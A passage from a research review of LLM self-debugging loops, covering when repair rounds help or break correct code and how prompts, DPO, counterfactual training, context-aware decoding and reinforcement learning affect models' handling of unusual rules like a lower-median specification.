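Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked for signs of Qwen's verdict in its internal activity. They asked Qwen whether each program contained a bug and kept those for which it gave "yes" or "no" a probability above 90%. At each layer, they averaged the activity separately for the "yes" and "no" groups and subtracted one average from the other. The difference was a direction associated with "buggy code", which they could add to or subtract from Qwen's activity while it worked, a technique called steering.

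Steering the model away from "buggy code" stopped it from making any edits, so it left correct programs intact but also repaired none of the incorrect ones. Steering it towards "buggy code" led to slightly more rounds of fixing, but the model increasingly tried to replace code that wasn't in the file, which ended the run.

When the "buggy" direction was added, Qwen wrote both that a program printing "Hello, World!" was correct and that it contained a bug. When the direction was subtracted, Qwen accepted a program printing "Hello, Word!" as correct.

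The researchers built the steering direction from Qwen's own verdicts rather than from test results, so it tracks the model's assessment of the code. Steering changes how readily the model edits code but doesn't help it distinguish an odd but valid line from a broken one.

### Loops with real test results

Bug-fixing loops perform very differently when they receive trustworthy test results. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair each program that failed. The model saw the problem, its previous program and the error message. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on a cleaned-up version of MBPP. The table shows the share of MBPP problems that four of the models had solved after each round.

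| Model | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7% | 86.4% | 89.5% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.8% | 81.7% | 85.6% | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8% | 86.8% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% |

These curves can't go down because the loop stops editing a program once it passes the same tests that determine its score. The measured damage rate is therefore zero by design.

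Models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names on HumanEval, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and returned a wrong result. Wrong results usually come from a misapplied rule, and the error message often gives little information about what went wrong.

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, allowed up to ten attempts on 32 problems that models had often failed. After a wrong answer, the model received the input, the expected output, its own output and all its earlier attempts. The two reasoning models kept improving over many rounds, while the other two often levelled off after one or two. When DeepSeek-R1 gave a wrong answer in Python, its next version passed more tests 60% of the time, compared with 29% for DeepSeek-V3.

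Zhang and Kothari did not measure how often a revision made a program worse, but it happened in one of their examples. DeepSeek-R1 failed a problem ten times because its program was too slow. Its fifth version passed 99.85% of the tests and its sixth passed 99.56%, so a loop that returns its latest version would have lost the best one.

### Why the gains come early

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (*Is Three the Magic Number?*, 2026) found that the first three or four repairs produced most of the improvement across several programming tools. In one tool, they compared including the tests in the first prompt with revealing them only through feedback. The first repair increased the number of completed tasks by 4.6% on average when the model had already seen the tests, but increased that number almost tenfold when the model hadn't. Much of the early gain thus comes from information the model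 previously lacked, and later rounds provide less new information.

*The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan, 2025) reports that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts, and recommends starting from scratch at that point. But the success rate would fall even if the model's ability stayed the same, because the model tends to fix the easy bugs first. Suppose that in each round a model has an 80% chance of fixing each of the easy bugs, which make up half the total, and a 10% chance of fixing each of the others. It will fix about 45% of the bugs in the first round, 23% of those left in the second and 13% of those left in the third. Its success rate falls by about 70% between the first and third rounds, even though its ability hasn't changed.

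Comparing fresh attempts with repair directly is a better way to decide whether to start over. Arimbur found that five independent attempts solved more HumanEval problems than repair did for Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%), but fewer for Llama 3.3 70B (90.9% against 93.3%). The independent attempts also used more randomness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the error messages.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

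A review often ends in a diagnosis, such as "the function forgets to average the middle values", and the next round acts on it. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, tested what happens when the diagnosis is wrong. Five models tried to repair 538 faulty Python programs with a correct diagnosis, with none, or with one that confidently blamed the wrong part of the code. Their paired results give these success rates:

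| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

The three open models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder, repaired fewer programs when given a wrong diagnosis than when given none, even though they mostly recognised that the diagnosis was wrong when asked separately. Jaiswal and colleagues' term for this, "blind obedience", overstates the effect, since every model still repaired more than half of the programs despite the wrong diagnosis.

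They then gave the models more wrong diagnoses on programs that the first one had made worse, and afterwards let the models try to repair the programs without misleading advice. Most of the programs were still broken after five rounds. However, the models had already failed on these programs, so some may have been harder to repair.

Extra material in the prompt can also lead a model to break correct code when nobody intends to mislead it. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, and 100 when the prompt also included material produced by another model.

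In the median example, the same model may write both the diagnosis and the fix. If it calls the lower median a bug in its first review, it starts the next round with a wrong diagnosis as well as the code. Passing on the failing input and its expected output would at least let the model check the diagnosis, provided the expected output is right.

### Rewriting in place of repairing

A model can also remove an unusual rule while fixing something else. Suppose a lower-median function crashes on an empty list. The model could add a check for empty lists, or it could rewrite the whole function from memory and average the two middle values of even-length lists. If the tests contain only odd-length and empty lists, both versions pass.

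*Precise Debugging Benchmark* measures this tendency through precision, roughly the share of edited lines that needed editing. On 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76% of the time with a precision of 40%, although the prompt asked for minimal changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often, with a precision of 72%. On a harder set with larger bugs, GPT-5.5 passed 84% of the time with a precision of 61%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85% of the time with a precision of 78%. More debugging rounds and test feedback raised pass rates but did not improve precision.

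Unneeded edits are sometimes harmless, but they can introduce new bugs. In a sample of failed repairs that included some correct edits, 39% fixed every original bug but failed because of new ones.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Wang-Lin and colleagues' finding that whole-file repair did less damage than single edits. Their single-edit loop prompted the model to find another bug after every change, so it could produce many small edits that didn't fit together. Making fewer unnecessary changes is probably safer, but limiting the size of each change doesn't reduce the number of unnecessary ones if the loop keeps prompting for more.

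### When to stop

A debugging loop should stop changing a program once it passes trustworthy tests. If the program fails, two to four repair attempts capture most of the likely gain, although a reasoning model may benefit from more on a hard problem. The loop should also keep the best version so far and stop if a repair reproduces an earlier version. These rules don't work if the loop relies on tests the model wrote and those tests are wrong.

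Without tests, the decision depends on how much of the code is already correct. Reitich writes the change from one more round as:

change in the share correct = (1 − p)a − pb

The change is positive only if p is below a/(a + b), which is also the long-run limit. At the rates above, another round of Gemini's single edits would help only if fewer than 17% of the programs were correct.

High starting accuracy makes revision riskier, as *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) also points out. If 75% of programs are correct, another round of revision helps only if the repair rate is more than three times the damage rate. At 95%, the repair rate must be more than 19 times the damage rate.

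Newer models that can see the specification do far better. In Farrag's study, the reviewing models found nearly all the faulty programs, and 93% of their proposed fixes passed the tests, which implies that they repaired about 92% of the faulty programs. Even if every fix they proposed for correct code had broken it, they would have damaged 5.9% of the correct programs. In that worst case, one review would fix more programs than it broke as long as fewer than about 94% were correct to begin with.

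That threshold is an average over ordinary programs. Reitich found that average rates can predict poorly when the mix of tasks changes. A model will probably damage correct code more often when the rule behind the code looks wrong. If the model broke half of such programs, the threshold would fall from 94% to about 65%.

Running a debugging loop until the model finds no more bugs is a bad way to check code that implements an unusual rule. Suppose that in each round a model has a 5% chance of replacing the lower median with the average, and never changes it back. After 20 rounds, only 36% of the functions would still be correct. The loop would also tend to stop soon after the mistake, because the model would no longer find anything odd in the code. Keeping the current version unless the model can name an input for which the program's output contradicts the specification would be safer. A correct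 lower-median function has no such input, although a model that misreads the specification may still report one.

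## Prompts and training that counter the bias

Requiring a model to name a failing input before it changes any code can reduce the harm, but it doesn't remove the model's assumption that a median function should average the two middle values. Some researchers try to change the model's behaviour directly, using prompts that steer it towards tests it would otherwise skip or training that rewards it for following unusual conditions. Several of these methods work well by their designers' own measures, but few studies check whether they also make a model abandon correct answers or accept wrong information.

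### Two prompts borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted two techniques psychologists had developed for human players of Wason's game. In *Think-in-Opposites*, the model is told to pick one feature of an example, construct a triple that is opposite in that respect, and test it. Suppose the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is "all even". A model that has guessed "the second and third numbers are equal" would test a triple in which they differ, such as 2, 4, 6. That triple fits the hidden rule, so the guess is wrong.

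*Dual-Goal* labels triples that fit the rule "DAX" and triples that don't "MED", and the model must announce a rule for each. In the same game, it might announce that DAX triples have equal second and third numbers and that MED triples have unequal ones. It then tries 2, 4, 6 as an example of MED and learns that the triple is DAX. The model can keep its habit of trying cases that should fit, because a positive test of the MED rule is also a negative test of the DAX rule.

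The table shows the share of the 80 number games that models solved with each prompt.

| Setting | Plain instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six settings with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Average of five settings without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 73% | 78% | 78% |

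Jhaveri and colleagues report that the two prompts raised success from 42% to 56%, averaged across both prompts in the settings with thinking. Without thinking, Think-in-Opposites helped a little and Dual-Goal made results worse. Qwen3-32B solved eight games with Dual-Goal, all with its first announcement, so it never found a rule through testing. Keeping track of two rules may be too much for a model that has to answer immediately.

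Dual-Goal's effect also varied by rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 40% to 93% on rules about positive and negative numbers but fell from 87% to 53% on rules about odd and even numbers. Each percentage is based on only 15 games, so the size of either change is uncertain.

In the thinking settings, both prompts significantly increased the I:C ratio, so testing became less confirmatory. The extra incompatible tests may not have produced all of the gain, however. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules, told them that each was equally likely, and allowed four tests. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 69% to 78%. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that this version of the task was too easy for the choice of tests to matter much.

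The prompts may also help by making models think harder. Think-in-Opposites increased Qwen3-8B's output from about 1,090 tokens per turn to 1,720. But QwQ-32B wrote less with that prompt and still improved from 50% to 59%, so longer output can't be the whole explanation. A useful control would be a prompt that asks for equally careful thought without mentioning opposites.

A more serious gap is that any correct announcement counted as success, even if the model found the rule on turn 5 and dropped it on turn 6. Scoring the final announcement as well would show whether a prompt that encourages doubt makes models abandon correct rules.

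In the number game, every test gets a truthful answer, but a model debugging its own code can write the wrong expected output. For example, a model debugging its median function could use Think-in-Opposites to move from odd-length lists to even-length ones. If it then writes 2.5 as the expected output for [1, 2, 3, 4] when the correct function returns a different value, it will reject that function sooner than if it had kept testing odd-length lists.

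### Training a model on its own better tests

A prompt works only while it is present, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make the behaviour permanent through distillation. Distillation trains a model to imitate the outputs of another model, or its own outputs under a different prompt. The teacher played the number game with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. The student received the same game history with the plain instructions and learned to reproduce the teacher's next test and the reasoning before it.

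Let x be the game history with the plain instructions, and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the teacher's response. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

L(θ) = −E[Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)]

Here p_θ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, and E is the average over training examples. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

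The teacher played 1,600 games of 45 tests each, producing 72,000 training examples. The researchers kept the unsolved games and left out the announcements so that the student would learn how to test rather than which rules to guess. They then gave the student the plain instructions and measured its success on rules that were not in the training games.

| Student | Teacher | Success before | Success after | I:C before | I:C after |
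|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 21% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, plain instructions | 21% | 44% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with Think-in-Opposites | 21% | 59% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 41% | 64% | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Qwen3-8B's success doubled when it imitated Qwen3-32B under the plain instructions, although the larger model's I:C ratio was only 0.14. Much of that improvement must come from copying a more capable model's reasoning rather than from reduced bias. With the same teacher and student, adding Think-in-Opposites raised success by another 15 points, the best evidence in the experiment that the prompt contributed.

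The self-trained models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, have no such comparison because nobody trained either one on its own games under the plain instructions. Practice at the game could therefore account for part of their gains. The gain for Qwen3-8B also fell just short of statistical significance. On GSM8K's word problems, no student lost more than about 2 points, so the training did little general damage.

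### From numbers to blickets

The researchers next tried the trained models on the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study how children reason about causes. A player puts objects on a machine and sees whether it turns on. Some of the objects are "blickets". Depending on the hidden rule, the machine turns on when at least one blicket, all of them, or exactly one is on it. This version had four or eight objects, including two or three blickets. To succeed, a player had to name both the blickets and the rule.

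Suppose the machine turns on with objects 0 and 1, and the model guesses that the machine needs both. Thinking in opposites, the model would try object 0 alone. If the machine turns on again, the guess is wrong.

The Think-in-Opposites prompt raised the average solve rate on the 192 games by 9 percentage points for models in thinking mode, and Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 57% to 86%. The average hardly changed when models ran without thinking.

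Training on the number game raised Qwen3-32B's score on the Blicket test from 57% to 77%, with no special prompt during the test. Qwen3-8B rose only from 32% to 34%, or to 38% when it had learned from Qwen3-32B with Think-in-Opposites, and neither gain was statistically significant. So the larger model applied much of what it had learned to a new game, but there is no clear evidence that the smaller one did. The two games also have much in common. In both, for example, the model alternates between guessing and testing, and every test gets a truthful answer.

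### Mathematics with a truthful "incorrect"

The test of transfer to mathematics more closely resembles self-correction. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the models problems from AIME 2025 and from BeyondAIME, a harder set. After each wrong answer, they told the model it was incorrect and asked it to review its work, up to five times. The table shows the share of problems solved by the last retry for the models that had taught themselves in the number game.

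| Model | AIME 2025, original | AIME 2025, trained | BeyondAIME, original | BeyondAIME, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 80% | 52% | 54% |

The gains were statistically significant for Qwen3-8B but not for Qwen3-32B. In the Blicket results, only the larger model clearly improved, so it seems less likely that one general skill explains both sets of gains. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The published significance test implies that the trained Qwen3-8B solved ten that the original missed, and missed two that the original solved.

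These scores include problems that a model solved on its first attempt, so they don't isolate the benefit of reviewing. More importantly for self-debugging, the experiment always revealed when an answer was wrong and stopped the questioning once a model gave a correct one. Models therefore never had to decide whether to revise an answer or defend a correct one, which is when they might reject a valid but counterintuitive rule. The experiment lacked a control that neutrally asked models to review correct answers as well as wrong ones and counted how many correct answers each model abandoned.

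### Contrastive training on an unusual rule

Distillation trains a model only on answers to imitate, while contrastive training pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one for the same prompt. When the goal is to counter a habit, the preferred answer follows the unusual rule and the rejected answer follows the habit.

The usual method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss for one pair is:

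L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])

The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model.

In the median example, x is the lower-median specification, y⁺ is the function that returns the lower value, and y⁻ is the function that averages. Suppose the original model gives y⁺ a probability of 0.2 and y⁻ a probability of 0.6, and β is 0.5. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3, the ratios become 2.5 and 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.37.

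The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare. If the probabilities fell to 0.1 and 0.06, the ratios would be 0.5 and 0.1, and the loss would again be 0.37. The model would have learned to avoid averaging, but it would also write the correct function half as often as before. Researchers therefore need to check what the trained model writes.

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, used this method to make models follow a supplied passage that contradicts what they have learned. In one example, the passage was edited to make the English footballer Bobby Moore American and Željko Komšić president of the United States. When asked for the head of state of Moore's country, the model should prefer "Željko Komšić" to "Charles III". The table shows how often models followed the passage on questions that involved a single altered fact.

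| Model | Original | Trained to imitate preferred answers | Trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Training the model to imitate the preferred answers made almost no difference, which suggests that the rejected answers were essential. It could also mean that the imitation training was too weak, since a model that had learned to imitate the preferred answers should follow the passage more often.

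Whether this training is desirable depends on where the text in the prompt comes from. A user who asks for the lower median is deciding what the function should do, so the model has no better source for the rule. But a debugging prompt also contains code comments, earlier reviews and expected outputs, any of which may be wrong. A model trained to accept whatever its prompt contains might accept a mistaken expected output of 2.5 as readily as the specification.

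Bi and colleagues checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and scores changed by at most about 2 points. But those questions came without a passage, so the test couldn't measure whether the models had started accepting passages too readily. A better control would include passages the model should reject, such as ones the user has marked as unreliable.

### Counterfactual pairs

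A model trained only on lower-median specifications can reduce its loss by learning to return the lower middle value every time, regardless of the specification, which would replace one habit with another. Counterfactual training prevents this by pairing prompts that differ only in one condition that changes the right answer. One prompt asks for the lower middle value and the other for the average, so the preferred answer for each prompt is the rejected answer for the other.

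DPO's loss shows why no fixed habit can succeed on both prompts. Let m be the amount in brackets after σ, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the lower-median function. If the shift is the same for both prompts, the total loss is:

−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)

If the model shifts by the same m on both prompts, the total loss is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 1.39. A shift of m = 2 in favour of the lower median reduces the loss on one prompt to 0.13 but raises it on the other to 2.13. The model can get below 1.39 only by shifting in different directions for the two prompts, which requires it to use the condition. Shifting by 2 in the right direction each time would give a total loss of 0.25.

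Ordinary preference training often seems to miss this. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026), which mainly concerns models that describe images, introduces a measure of how much the context contributes to a learned preference. The measure was close to zero for existing DPO-style methods, and models with lower values were more likely to describe objects that were not in the image. Adding a loss term that rewards use of the context reduced these errors, and the method also worked in text-only settings.

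Training on counterfactual examples doesn't always work either. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples that required it to accept a premise and reason from it. When the premise merely added a fact, such as that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables, accuracy rose from 60–75% to about 90%. When the premise contradicted what the model knew, accuracy started near 50%, no better than guessing, and improved only slightly.

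Some of those questions may have been unclear. In one, the model had to assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then decide whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The intended answer seems to be yes, because cacti grow in deserts, but it's unclear from the prompt whether the model should set aside everything else known about rain.

Yamin and colleagues avoided such ambiguity in a second experiment by training small models from scratch on an invented network of facts. They then trained the models to answer questions under an altered premise, which was relevant to two-thirds of the questions and irrelevant to the rest. The models quickly learned the shortcut of repeating the item named in the premise, and they never did well on questions where the premise was irrelevant. When the researchers mixed these questions of both kinds into the original training instead of adding them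 afterwards, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question.

The irrelevant premise is a useful control for code too. Given a note that the *median* function must return the lower value, a model should change that function and leave the *mean* function alone.

### Context-aware decoding

A related method from 2023, context-aware decoding, applies a contrast without any training. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token twice, once with the important context and once without it. The method then favours tokens that the context has made more likely:

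score(y) = (1 + α) log P(y | context, task) − α log P(y | task)

The constant α sets the strength of the contrast, and the scores are converted back into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose the model is choosing between code that returns the lower middle value and code that averages the two middle values. It gives the lower value a probability of 40% when the prompt includes the specification's sentence about even-length lists, and 5% when it doesn't. The sentence influences the model, but not enough to overcome its habit of averaging. With α = 0.5, the probability of the lower value rises to about 70%.

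The method amplifies any text used as the context, whether or not it is right. If the context includes a self-generated test that expects 2.5, decoding will push the model towards averaging. In a debugging loop, it would be safer to apply the contrast to the user's specification alone and leave the earlier drafts, reviews and tests in both versions of the prompt. A suitable control would add an irrelevant sentence to the specification and check that amplifying that sentence doesn't change correct code.

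### When training teaches too much distrust

Making models more sceptical carries the opposite risk. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, measured it with 1,000 questions in four versions: with no added context, with a hint towards a wrong answer, with a hint towards the right answer, and with irrelevant text. Misleading hints still affect strong recent models, lowering GPT-5.5's accuracy from 96.0% to 86.1%.

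The researchers then tried several remedies on smaller models. One was DPO on only prompts with misleading hints. Their own method, SCOPE, used DPO on equal numbers of all four versions. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B.

| Remedy | No context | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% |
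| DPO on misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

The one-sided training gave the highest accuracy with misleading hints, but it cut accuracy with correct hints from 78.5% to 56.4%. That drop would not show up in a test that used only misleading hints. A model that simply ignored hints would have scored about 71%, the accuracy without any hints. The trained model scored much lower, so it had apparently learned to avoid whatever answer a hint suggested.

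The effect was much milder in Qwen3-4B, where one-sided training lowered accuracy with correct hints from 98.1% to 95.4%. A stronger model can often work out the answer without the hint, so ignoring a correct hint lowers its accuracy less. SCOPE avoided the loss in both models, but a plain warning produced most of the same resistance without training.

Before anyone could recommend SCOPE for unusual rules, its training would need a fifth version of each question, in which a legitimate condition changes the right answer. In the four existing versions, the added text never changed the right answer, but a specification can. If a model learns that surprising text in a prompt should not affect its answer, it may treat "return the lower of the two middle values" as another misleading hint.

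### Reinforcement learning for self-correction

The methods described so far train a model on answers prepared in advance. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. Research on self-correction has moved towards reinforcement learning because imitation worked poorly. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) summarises two failures that Kumar and colleagues found in 2024. Models trained on worked corrections either learned to fix the original model's mistakes but not their own new ones, or wrote a good first answer and then hardly revised it. Kumar and colleagues' alternative, SCoRe, uses two stages of reinforcement learning.

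Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. This brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. Models that identified an error often repeated it in the "correction". The inserted errors differed from those the models made themselves, and training on the inserted errors transferred poorly to the models' own.

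For code, the reward usually comes from tests. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) describes training that rewards each version of a program if it passes its tests and maximises the total reward. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and the model writes two versions. The model earns 2 points for keeping a correct program, 1 for breaking it, 1 for repairing a wrong program, and 0 for leaving it wrong. A harmful revision loses as many points as a successful one gains, so the reward favours leaving correct code alone.

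Training that starts only from errors gives a model no reason to keep a step that looks odd but is right. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) includes a contrastive loss of this type, which trains the model to prefer a correction over another mistake after a wrong step. A model could reduce this loss by learning to correct whatever came before. To prevent this, the training would need matching examples in which the previous step looks odd but is right, and the preferred answer continues from it.

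Rewards from tests also depend on which problems the training includes. If 99 in 100 median problems require the average, a model that always averages earns 99% of the available reward. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen the habit, even with perfect tests. Counterfactual pairs would help too, since always averaging would earn only half the reward.

*MURPHY* (2025) trains models over several rounds of writing and running code. It solved up to 6 percentage points more problems than the best earlier method of this kind, with the clearest gains on medium and hard problems. The share of problems solved depends on both how many wrong programs the model fixes and how many correct ones it breaks, so counting the broken ones separately would show whether the model had also learned when to stop revising.

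### Practice on bugs that a model invents

Because good examples of bugs are scarce, *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) has one model both create and fix bugs. To create a bug, the model edits a correct program until at least one test fails, and its reward is highest when the bug is neither trivial nor impossible to fix. To fix a bug, it receives the task, the faulty program and the test results, and it gets a reward if its repair passes every test.

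Without guidance, the model drifted towards generating bugs that were difficult but unlike any found in practice. It got better at fixing the bugs it generated but, later in training, worse at fixing bugs that people had written. To counter this, the researchers used 900 realistic bugs. They gave the generator extra reward for producing bugs that resembled them, and sometimes trained the fixer on them directly.

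| Training | Bugs fixed, average of four sources |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play with realistic bugs for the fixer | 29.5% |
| Self-play with a reward for realistic bugs | 30.9% |
| Both (anchored self-play) | 36.1% |

The drift, which the outside examples corrected, resembles a debugging loop in which the model writes both the code and the tests. In both cases, the model gets better at meeting a standard it set itself.

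Choi and colleagues also tested stronger models without this training. GPT-5.2 fixed 67.7% of the bugs that people had inserted, with or without test results. When the mistakes came from a small Qwen model's attempts at the same tasks, GPT-5.2 fixed only 19.7% without test results and 44.9% with them. One possible reason is that mistakes typical of language models look right to another language model. But the inserted bugs were a few small edits to a correct solution, which probably made them easier to find and fix.

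Every program in the training and the benchmark was faulty, so the fixer could do well by always assuming there was a bug. Adding correct programs, some with unusual rules and some with a mistaken test, would show whether the training makes a model better at recognising bugs or only more likely to change code.

### Measuring both risks at once

None of the studies reported here measures how often a model rejects a valid rule while debugging its own code. Jhaveri and colleagues leave debugging to future work. The methods may well help with debugging, but a model that has learned to doubt its guesses may abandon a correct function, and one that has learned to accept odd rules may approve real mistakes.

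Measuring only one of these errors can make a method look much better than it is. Suppose a model accepts 30% of correct lower-median functions and 5% of faulty ones, and training raises these figures to 90% and 60%. The model now accepts three times as many correct functions, but if half the functions are faulty, its accuracy has risen only from 62.5% to 65%.

A fair test could combine two specifications with two functions and ask the model for a neutral review of each combination:

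| Specification | Function returns the lower value | Function averages |
|---|---|---|
| Lower middle value | Accept | Reject |
| Average of the middle values | Reject | Accept |

A model must compare the function with the specification to get all four verdicts right. It gets only two right if it always accepts, always rejects, always prefers the average, or always prefers the lower value.

The test should use rules that were absent from training and include functions that are wrong under both specifications, such as one that fails to sort the list. Researchers could run it before and after any of these treatments to check whether the treatment makes the model reject more functions that match their specifications or accept more that don't.
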